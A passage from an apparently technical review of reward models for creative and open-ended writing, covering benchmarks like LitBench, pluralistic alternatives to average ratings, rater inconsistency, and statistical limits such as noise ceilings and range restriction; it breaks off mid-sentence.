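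The test measures trained annotators' view of creativity, not the average human rating. Three annotators judged each text using a detailed guide. An ordinary reader might prefer a competent, predictable story to an original one, and a reward model that agreed with that reader would do worse on this test.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that a model may need to reason before it gives a verdict in order to judge writing well. They contrast the score-only models' 52.7% with 81.8% for generative reward models, but 81.8% is the best generative model's result, and only in English. The six generative results average 64.6%, and the weakest model was at chance in Chinese. The 14 general language models that the team tried as judges averaged 53.9%, and those built for reasoning did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special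 reasoning mode, got 68.7%. The training and the underlying model seem at least as likely as reasoning to explain the best result.

The team also found that accuracy varied widely between genres and took this as a sign that models rely on superficial cues. Some of that variation is probably due to chance. AceMath got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and the larger Skywork model got 81.8%, but this category probably contains only 11 pairs, since those scores match 2/11 and 9/11 and nearly all the others are also multiples of 1/11.

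### Training on readers' choices

One reply to this view is that reward models fail at judging taste because nobody has trained them to do it. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LitBench* with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like.

Upvotes are a noisy signal, so the team put most of its work into choosing pairs. It dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so it kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the more popular story was also longer, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer test pairs.

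An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss picked the more popular story 78% of the time. The best general language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time without training on the task, and small open models did so between 58% and 66% of the time. A generative reward model that answered without reasoning also reached 78%, but one trained to write out its reasoning first reached only 72%. So a model that outputs a single number can learn a good deal about what readers like without reasoning.

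The models also learned more than how to detect bad writing. Both stories in each pair had at least 10 upvotes, and when the team read 50 pairs, they found that grammatical errors and incoherence generally didn't distinguish the losers. Winning stories often had a twist or an unexpected joke, while many losing ones felt dry or were hard to follow. The team also trained a simple model on 32 automatically discovered features, and it predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. It scored stories higher for features such as a character's inner thoughts and witty dialogue, and lower for long passages of world-building.

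This shows that reward models can learn to tell good stories from better ones, at least on the forum they learned from. It is weaker evidence about near-ties, because the team had removed pairs with similar numbers of upvotes. Upvotes also differ from average ratings because they count the readers who saw a story and liked it enough to vote. The team acknowledges that humour, timing and the author's reputation can affect the count.

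To test whether the reward model's scores matched human preferences on new stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 43.6%. In the 2025 preprint of *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues gave these figures as 57% and 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

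That is a small advantage for the best of 64 stories over the worst. It isn't directly comparable with the 78% because it counts individual votes, and readers who disagree with the majority will vote against even a perfect model's choice. Stories from two related chatbots may also be too similar for readers to have a clear preference, as Jiang and colleagues' work on repetition suggests. Without knowing how much the readers agreed with one another, we can't tell whether the model failed to detect real differences or there were few to detect.

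Results on other writing benchmarks are less encouraging. Fein and colleagues ran their best model on five sets of comparisons collected by others, mostly of model-written texts and edited drafts. It got 66.8% right on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. Its training on human-written Reddit stories evidently helped it little in judging most of these texts.

### Following the brief

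Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, report much higher figures for a reward model built for writing, but they measured something else. They started with prompts that contained several requirements about content, style, format or length. A language model answered the full prompt, then a version with one requirement removed at random, then three versions with progressively more removed. The team assumed that each removal made the answer worse, so they had a correct ranking of the five answers without anyone having to judge them.

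They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs made in the same way and compared its rankings with the correct ones using a form of Kendall correlation. The table also shows how often each scorer got the whole ranking right.

| Scorer | Correlation × 100 | Whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' model, 7B | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 75.4 | 32.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 82.5 | 45.3% |
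| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4% |

The new model clearly beat both Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which come from the same family as the 8-billion-parameter model that led seven benchmarks in 2025. But it had the advantage of training on the same kind of pairs as the test. A general language model ten times its size did about as well without that training.

More importantly, the test measures whether an answer does what the prompt asked. If someone requests a formal letter of 200 words and gets a chatty one of 500, most people will agree on what went wrong, and the annotators' near-perfect rankings confirm that such differences are clear. The test doesn't measure differences in charm between two letters that both meet the request. If anything, the results fit the view that scores separate good answers from bad ones. Even the weaker Skywork model ordered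 about 88% of pairs correctly, far above the 47% to 53% that older Skywork models achieved on creative writing.

Ren and colleagues also used their model to train chatbots. One 7-billion-parameter chatbot improved from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing, and its literature and art score rose from 53.0 to 59.0. As Fein and colleagues point out, WritingBench uses language models as judges, so the improvement doesn't show whether human readers would enjoy the new texts more.

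## The view that the average rating is the wrong target

Some people think the average rating is the wrong target because disagreement about open-ended answers often comes from real differences between people, which the average hides. Suppose every rater gives one joke a 3 out of 5, while half of them give a second joke a 5 and the other half give it a 1. Both jokes average 3, so a reward model that matched average ratings perfectly would score them the same, even though a chatbot with information about its users' tastes could delight half of them with the second joke.

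Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a minimal example with two equally common types of user and two possible answers. One type gets a value of 1 from the first answer and 0 from the second, and the other type gets the reverse. Any system that treats everyone alike, even one that picks at random, gives users an average value of 0.5. Choosing the answer according to each user's type raises that average to 1.

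*Judging with Confidence* (2025) draws on psychology to explain why people who see the same evidence can reasonably reach different verdicts. They may disagree about what they are judging or weigh the same features differently. For example, one reader may judge a metaphor about time mainly on originality and another mainly on clarity. According to the paper, many annotation methods treat such differences as errors to cancel out, but recent work on subjective tasks has found that some of these differences are reproducible.

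### What pairwise training recovers

Apart from the objection to the average itself, a reward model trained on pairwise choices from a mixed population may not even recover that average. Here are invented ratings for two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 60% of raters | 4 | 3 |
| Rating from the other 40% | 1 | 5 |
| Average human rating | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

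Bradley-Terry training scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, although A's average rating is one point lower. The majority rates A only one point above B, while the minority rates B four points above A, but the training counts each choice equally regardless of the size of the rating gap. A model trained on the ratings with a squared-error loss would instead output 2.8 for A and 3.8 for B.

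Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result about such cases. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity named after an old voting rule:

Borda count of A = the average, over all the answers, of the probability that a random rater prefers A

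The training loss is lowest when the formula predicts the number of wins each answer actually gets. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every other answer, so an answer with more wins must get a higher score.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but can go against it when there are more. If we add answer C, a weaker version of B that everyone rates one point lower, A still beats B 60% of the time and also beats C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons and now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both effects among the known failings of the Borda count: near-copies can change the winner, and the winner can lose to another option head to head.

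The Borda count also gives less weight to strong feelings than the average rating does. An answer's Borda count can be computed as the share of answers that each rater likes less, averaged over the raters, so it doesn't matter how much less they like them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly well-off users. These users slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, and the students who need it lose a lot. However, the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under a Borda count, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the model.

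Scores and averages do rank answers in the same order if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. This condition is least plausible when a prompt has both safe answers and divisive ones. Without it, comparisons may not contain enough information to recover the order of the averages. Suppose 60% of raters had given A 5 and B 1, and the other 40% had given A 3 and B 4. A would average 4.2 and B 2.2, but A would still win 60% of comparisons.

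These examples assume that everyone always chooses the answer they like more. Real people are less consistent when they care little, so their choices contain some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average value a system loses by learning from such choices. They call the measure distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the value that the trained system achieves. If each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a consistency of β, the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person is

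(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

With β at 1, a person chooses their favourite answer over a worthless one 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. With β at 10, they practically always choose it, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it, and the limit rises to 5.0.

Ordinary RLHF can do far worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner". Their analysis limits how large rewards can get and focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the chatbot gave before RLHF.

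These are worst cases, and they are a poor guide to typical losses. Brodkey and colleagues also ran an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results with held-out ratings. A method that served everyone the same mix of coffees had a distortion of 1.28 in the worst-off group, meaning a better mix could have given that group 28% more value. Their own method, which could serve groups differently, reduced this to 1.08.

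The Borda result is also less exact for real reward models, since each answer in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities when each comparison has a single labeller. That would prevent B's victory in the three-answer example, but it wouldn't help in the original two-answer example, where the majority prefers the answer with the lower average.

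### Whether raters have preferences at all

Both arguments depend on raters having preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often may not have them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and give different answers a few months later.

The paper sorts annotations into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to give a rating. People form constructed preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Measurement artefacts come from problems with the task, such as confusing instructions. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and when the question is reworded.

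Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to similar material on a scale of up to 100 points. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, 19.9% of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of 673 pairs did. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater scored two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

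The team then classified 44 PRISM cases in which one person's ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. It judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and only 1 a genuine preference that was still unsettled. Because the team selected only inconsistent ratings, these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are in general. About 80% of the similar pairs in PRISM were consistent by the team's standard.

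Inconsistency is a bigger problem if it pushes ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

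### When several answers are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, accept that people have real preferences, but they object to choosing a single winning answer. Malaysians asked when their country became independent might reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Training towards the more popular answer could suppress the other valid one.

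In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable answers.

That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because people accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence. On the use of Malay in private companies, for example, all three people accepted a pragmatic answer, and two of them also accepted a less pragmatic one because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

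The average itself is not necessarily the problem. If all three raters accept one answer and two of them accept another, the averages are 100% and 67%, and both answers can get high scores. The second is lost only when a system keeps just the top answer or trains hard towards it. Pairwise data make this loss more likely, because a forced choice always produces a winner, even when the rater would have been happy with either answer.

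### Models of individual raters

One remedy is to adjust the score to the person. Some people rarely give more than 60 out of 100, while others start at 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps one shared reward model and converts its score into a predicted rating for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × score + offset

The method first fits this line separately for each rater, using their past ratings. With few ratings the line is unreliable, so the method then moves its slope towards the average slope:

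final slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimated slope, also as a variance. If the two are equal, w is 0.5, and a rater with an estimated slope of 12 in a population averaging 8 gets a final slope of 10. As the rater scores more answers, V falls and their own estimated slope gets more weight. The offset works the same way.

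Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters. With one line for all raters, the root-mean-square error was 25.5 points out of 100. Using a separate line for each rater reduced it to 23.7, and moving those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the shared line's error. On PluriHarms, the improvement was 9.7%. The method beats the shared line only once a rater has supplied about five ratings, and even with the full PRISM data it made predictions worse for 28% of raters. In another test, on ratings of coherence, it more than doubled the error for two of the four language models.

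This remedy corrects for how people use the scale, and most of the improvement came from learning which raters are generous. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and the gain was much the same even when Raj shuffled the scores to make them meaningless. As long as each rater's line slopes upwards, every rater gets the same ranking of answers, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. The method therefore couldn't represent both groups in the example where one prefers A and the other prefers B.

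Representing different tastes requires a separate ranking for each rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a method that learns a few shared reward functions and gives each rater weights for combining them. If one function happened to track humour and another brevity, a rater's weights would show how much they cared about each, though in practice the functions may be hard to interpret. To add a rater, the method only has to estimate new weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

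A sample of these personal models then acts as a jury. Each model ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Chatbots tend to produce clusters of similar answers, so Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, in which near-copies of an answer can't change the outcome. The demonstration used simulated raters with values from different centuries, so it shows how the procedure works but not whether it would satisfy real people better than averaging would.

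### Scores with a spread

Other remedies keep one model for everyone but have it predict how widely opinions vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in value came from differences between answers, with the rest coming from disagreement about the same answer. This share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without telling the model which was which. So the method could detect that the data mixed two standards.

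However, predicting a spread doesn't solve the problem with A and B. Under this formula, an answer that wins more than half its comparisons with another must have the higher mean, so a model that correctly predicts A's 60% win rate will still rank A above B.

Pairwise data also don't fully determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two fixed thresholds, called anchors. Suppose that 84% of opinions put an answer above 2 and 16% put it above 4. On a bell curve, these thresholds are one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares were 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 3 but the standard deviation would be about 2.

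Few preference datasets contain such labels, so the team made its own from the scores of an existing reward model or the ratings of an LLM judge. With a 3-billion-parameter model and labels from an LLM judge, training on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%. But accuracy on real users' choices from Preference Proxy Evaluations fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Training on HelpSteer3, another such dataset, raised accuracy by 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 points on the users' choices. This pattern suggests that the labels, which contain no direct information about how much people disagree, mostly passed on the judge's knowledge of what makes an answer good.

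*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that opinions follow a bell curve, since one group may like an answer and another dislike it. Its method borrows a technique from image generation. During training, the researchers add random noise to known ratings, and a small network learns to remove it using a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible rating. It repeats this 32 times to get a predicted distribution of ratings.

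The team compared these predictions with HelpSteer2's repeated human ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Raters differed by at least two points on the helpfulness of 43.5% of answers, and 24.3% of answers got both low and high ratings. The team measured the gap between predicted and human ratings with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It was 0.80 points for the new model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. On correctness, the new model's distance was also smaller (0.85 versus 1.02), but the baseline did slightly better on the two other measures.

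The model also predicted separate groups of opinions more often when people disagreed. It did so for 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings, compared with 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. This is good evidence that disagreement is partly predictable from the text, but a predicted split is weak evidence that raters disagreed about a particular answer, because the model often predicted one where they nearly agreed. The team didn't compare the model with one that predicts a separate bell curve for each answer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from allowing several groups.

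### The case for keeping the average

Defenders of the average point out that many uses need a single ranking of answers. A product description on a public website has to work for all its readers, and a chatbot that knows nothing about a user can't tailor its answer. Best-of-n selection also has to pick one answer, even if the reward model predicts how much raters will disagree. When Wang and colleagues penalised answers with a wide spread of predicted ratings, their selection results improved by only 0.06 to 0.38 points.

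Every alternative way of combining opinions has problems too. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two theorems to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen proved that a rule that always respects unanimous preferences can't also guarantee even two people the final say over their own private matters. Average ratings avoid Arrow's theorem because they use more than rankings, but only by assuming that one person's 4 means the same as another's, an assumption Raj's method tries to correct. Even the Borda count has merits. It never ranks B above A if everyone prefers A, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes.

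Averages are also more stable than estimates of individual taste, because the quirks of many raters cancel out. A personal model may have to learn someone's taste from ten choices, some of which they would make differently next week. Anyone with the ratings can recompute their average and check who supplied them. Freedman argues that combining preferences openly makes the result easier to audit and debate than training a reward model on pooled choices. A published average can be audited and debated too, so this is an argument against relying on the trained score alone.

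Finally, some disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If we ignore ties, we would expect this rate from people who choose the answer they really prefer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows how easily we could mistake inconsistency for a difference in taste. If someone rates the same greeting 10 and then 100, a personal model of them would have no stable taste to learn.

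### Telling noise from taste

To separate noise from lasting disagreement, researchers need the same people to rate the same answers again, after long enough to forget their first ratings. Suppose that, after correcting for how generous each rater is, ratings of an answer have a variance of 1.0. If the differences between people's first and second ratings have a variance of 1.2, the noise variance is half of that, or 0.6, because both ratings contain noise. The remaining 0.4 is lasting disagreement. Jiang and colleagues' 25 ratings per answer give a good estimate of total disagreement, but we can't divide it this way because each person rated an answer only once. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have anyone rate the same answer twice.

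Repeated ratings can't show why a disagreement persists. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording questions and changing the order of the answers to find preferences that depend on presentation. They also suggest interviewing raters about what they take the criteria to mean. Two raters can each be consistent but disagree because one thinks "helpful" means informative and the other thinks it means comforting. Clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement.

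Each person should also rate answers to many prompts, so that researchers can test whether that person's past disagreements with the average predict new ones. If people who prefer the river metaphor to the weaver also tend to agree with one another about jokes and poems, they probably share a taste that a personal model could learn. If their other choices are unrelated, a chatbot can't use the preference to choose answers to new prompts, even if the preference is real and lasting.

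## What a correlation between scores and ratings can show

The best of the six reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.46 with average human ratings, and the six averaged 0.33. People who doubt that scores can tell good answers apart cite correlations like these. Those who would use a score in place of a rater can reply that ratings are noisy and that the answers were very similar. To settle this, we need to know how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to the model rather than to the number of people who rated each answer, how much the answers differed, and how the researchers combined different prompts.

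### The noise ceiling

Imagine a perfect reward model whose score for each answer is the average rating that a whole population would give it. Even its scores wouldn't correlate perfectly with the data, because researchers can ask only a few people about each answer, and those few may be unusually kind or harsh. Let T be the variance of the true averages across answers, and E the variance of different people's ratings of the same answer. The mean of k ratings then has a variance of T + E/k. Its covariance with the perfect scores is T, because the sampling errors have nothing to do with the true averages. The correlation is therefore

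T / √(T × (T + E/k)) = √(T / (T + E/k))

Statisticians call the fraction T / (T + E/k) the reliability of the mean rating. It is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between answers, and it is also the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate groups of k people. Its square root is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation we can expect from any model. If a single rating has a reliability of ρ, the mean of k ratings has a reliability of

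kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, the mean of 3 ratings has a reliability of 0.43, which puts the ceiling on its correlation with the model's scores at about 0.65. The mean of 25 ratings has a reliability of 0.86 and a ceiling of about 0.93. Lasting differences in taste lower the ceiling just as careless ratings do, because both make a small group's average differ from the population's.

With 25 ratings per answer, noise probably explains little of the low correlations on the full set of 750 answers. Dividing a correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be with perfectly measured averages, and dividing 0.46 by 0.93 raises it only to about 0.50. Even if single ratings had a reliability of 0.05, the ceiling would still be 0.75.

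Other kinds of ratings can be even noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.138 for a single person's rating of how safe a place looked in an image. The ceiling on a model's correlation with the average rating rose from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten. The model's correlation was 0.262, only about 35% of the ceiling for that dataset, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its poor result.

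### One more person as a benchmark

A model's correlation with the average rating can be far below the ceiling and still match an additional rater's. The expected correlation between one person's ratings and the average of k other people's is √(ρ × the reliability of that average). In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters judged how fluently people spoke a second language. The ceiling for predicting their average was 0.99, but a single trained rater's correlation with it was 0.62.

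Researchers sometimes use the agreement between two people as the ceiling instead. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this generally sets the ceiling too low, because an average is less noisy than either person's ratings. The table gives all three yardsticks for different values of ρ.

| Reliability of one rating | Two people with each other | One person with the mean of 25 others | Perfect model with the mean of 3 | Perfect model with the mean of 25 |
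|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

If single ratings in Jiang and colleagues' data had a reliability of 0.1, the average reward model, with a correlation of 0.33, would predict the group's average rating better than another person would. At 0.2, only the best reward model would do so, and at 0.4 none would. The same correlations could therefore support or undermine the view that a score can replace a rater, depending on the reliability of single ratings, which can be estimated from the 18,750 individual ratings.

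*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to calculate the ceiling from ratings like these, even if some answers have more ratings than others or divide people more. The method divides the variance of each answer's ratings by that answer's number of ratings. The average of these results estimates the noise variance in the mean ratings. Subtracting this estimate from the variance of the mean ratings, dividing the difference by the variance of the mean ratings, and taking the square root gives the ceiling.

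To check the method, Cumlin split the raters in four datasets into two groups. The squared ceiling from one group should match the correlation between the groups' averages. For 1,349 films, both were 0.73. A standard reliability measure that assumes every item has the same number of ratings gave 0.90, probably because the films had anywhere from 5 to 583 ratings. The match was less close for one set of speech clips, where the two figures were 0.26 and 0.30. Cumlin recommends using the method with at least 50 items and three ratings per item.

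The scorer can be noisy too. A conventional reward model returns the same score each time, but an LLM judge may give the same answer 70 on one run and 80 on the next. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the human reliability by the model's own and taking the square root of the product, which gives the highest correlation we can expect. If the human averages have a reliability of 0.86 and two runs of a judge correlate at 0.8, that limit is 0.83. Averaging the judge's scores over several runs would raise the limit.

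### Leaving out the best and worst answers

Correlations also fall when researchers keep only answers of similar quality. Put scores and ratings on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1. The line that best predicts an answer's score from its rating then has a slope of r, and the scores scatter around it with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep a narrower range of answers, so that the standard deviation of the ratings falls to u. If the relationship is linear and the scatter is even, the slope and the scatter stay the same. But the line now contributes a variance of only u²r², so the correlation becomes

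u × r / √(u²r² + 1 − r²)

A correlation can fall with no change in the model if the ratings are less spread out, an effect called range restriction. For example, halving the spread of the ratings lowers a correlation of 0.46 to 0.23 / 0.917, or 0.25.

We can use the formula to check whether reward models really did worse on Jiang and colleagues' subset of similar answers. Their strictest rule kept 598 of the 750 answers, or 80%. On a bell curve, the rule would keep 82% and reduce the standard deviation to 0.69 of its original value. The table compares the correlations the formula then predicts with those the team found.

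| Scorer | All 750 answers | Predicted for the subset | Found in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| QRM, 27B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

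Range restriction accounts for most of the drop. The six reward models' average correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21, and the formula predicts 0.24. Most results are slightly below the prediction, so something else may also have lowered the correlations a little. But the gap could also be due to sampling error, since the margin of error for 598 answers is about 0.08 either way, or to discarded answers that were more extreme than a bell curve implies. Spearman correlations would fall by about as much under the same assumptions.

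These data give little reason to think that reward models have a special weakness with similar answers. The models seem to be about equally imprecise everywhere, and the imprecision matters more when the differences between answers are small. Either way, the score is a weak guide for a developer choosing between two good answers, but the explanation affects how to fix the problem. Adding near-ties to the training data would be the obvious remedy for a special weakness, whereas models that are imprecise everywhere need to get better at judging answers in general.

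A narrower spread in people's preferences could also explain the drop on similar pairs. Halving the spread would lower the Tulu 3 model's correlation from 0.40 to 0.21, the value the team found on the 300 most similar pairs. We would have to calculate the spread from the votes to know whether it halved.

Selecting answers that people disagree about restricts the range too. An answer that averages 4.9 can't have much disagreement, and an answer whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average 3. The ratings of disputed answers are also noisier. Suppose that average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 across all answers, and that individual ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1.0. With 25 raters, Cumlin's method gives a ceiling of 0.92 for the correlation. If these two figures were 0.3 and 1.3 for the disputed answers, their ceiling would be 0.50, so even a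 perfect model would appear to do much worse on them.

A model can still have a genuine weakness within a subset. Cumlin examined a model that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Its correlation with ratings was 0.87 on all clips, 0.62 on clean clips and 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion. The corresponding ceilings were 0.95, 0.82 and 0.70. If ratings were equally noisy throughout, these ceilings imply how much the spread of ratings narrowed in each subset, and the range-restriction formula then predicts correlations of 0.68 for clean clips and 0.60 for distorted ones. The narrower range would explain about three quarters of the drop for clean clips and just over half of the drop for distorted ones. The correlation for distorted clips is 0.21 below the prediction, so the model seems to judge them unusually badly.

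### Chance in small subsets

The smallest of Jiang and colleagues' subsets contained the 2% of answers with the most disagreement, which is 15 answers. To find the margin of error for a correlation r from n independent answers, statisticians first convert it to

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The Fisher transformation of a correlation r, artanh(r), has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of answers. With 15 answers, 1.96 standard errors is 0.57, which converts back to a correlation of 0.51. If a model's scores were unrelated to the ratings, 95% of samples of that size would give correlations between −0.51 and 0.51.

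Larger subsets also leave a lot of uncertainty. On the 120 most disputed answers, the Tulu 3 model's correlation was 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.47. That interval includes its correlation on all the answers, 0.46. Researchers would need about 385 answers to estimate a true correlation of zero to within 0.1. If those were the most disputed 2%, they would need ratings for more than 19,000 answers.

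Even these intervals are too narrow, because their calculation assumes that the answers are independent. The 750 answers respond to only 50 prompts, and a reward model that misjudges one answer to a prompt may misjudge the other 14 in the same way. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole prompts. They draw 50 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these correlations.

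### Do equally good answers get different scores?

At a correlation of 0.46, the scores of answers with the same average rating have a standard deviation 89% as large as that of all answers' scores (√(1 − 0.46²) = 0.89). A correlation this low might seem to confirm Jiang and colleagues' worry that reward models give "diverging scores" to equally good answers.

But the 89% is a share of an unknown total, so it doesn't show how much the scores of equally popular answers can differ. If a Bradley-Terry reward model gives two equally popular metaphors scores that differ by 0.2, the scores imply that 55% of people will choose the higher-scored one, which is close to the correct 50%. If the scores differ by 2, they imply 88%, which is badly wrong. Multiplying all the scores by ten would turn the first case into the second and leave every correlation unchanged. The 89% also covers answers to different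 prompts, and pairwise training doesn't require equally good answers to different prompts to have the same score.

To test the worry properly, researchers should take pairs of answers to the same prompt on which people's votes split evenly or most people said "similar", and measure the gaps between the scores. For a model trained on pairs, they could convert these gaps into forecasts of the votes and compare them with the actual votes. For other models, they could compare the gaps with those for pairs on which nearly everyone preferred the same answer. If the gaps are about as wide in both groups, the worry is justified.

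Jiang and colleagues' 500 pairs, with 25 votes each, would suit this test, but it would need the models' original scores. The team standardised the scores for its comparison with human ratings, and standardising removes the information about how far apart they originally were.

### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

A correlation pooled over many prompts depends on both how well a scorer recognizes which prompts tend to get good answers and how well it distinguishes better from worse answers to the same prompt. Suppose that chatbots usually answer requests for product descriptions well and requests for jokes badly. A scorer that gave every product description 80 and every joke 40 would have a good pooled correlation with people's ratings, even though it couldn't tell a good joke from a bad one. To measure the second ability, we calculate the within-prompt correlation by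 subtracting each prompt's mean score from its scores and its mean rating from its ratings, then correlating what remains.

The two are linked by a formula. Let Bₛ and Bₕ be the shares of the variance in scores and in ratings that lie between prompts, and let Wₛ and Wₕ be the shares within prompts. Then

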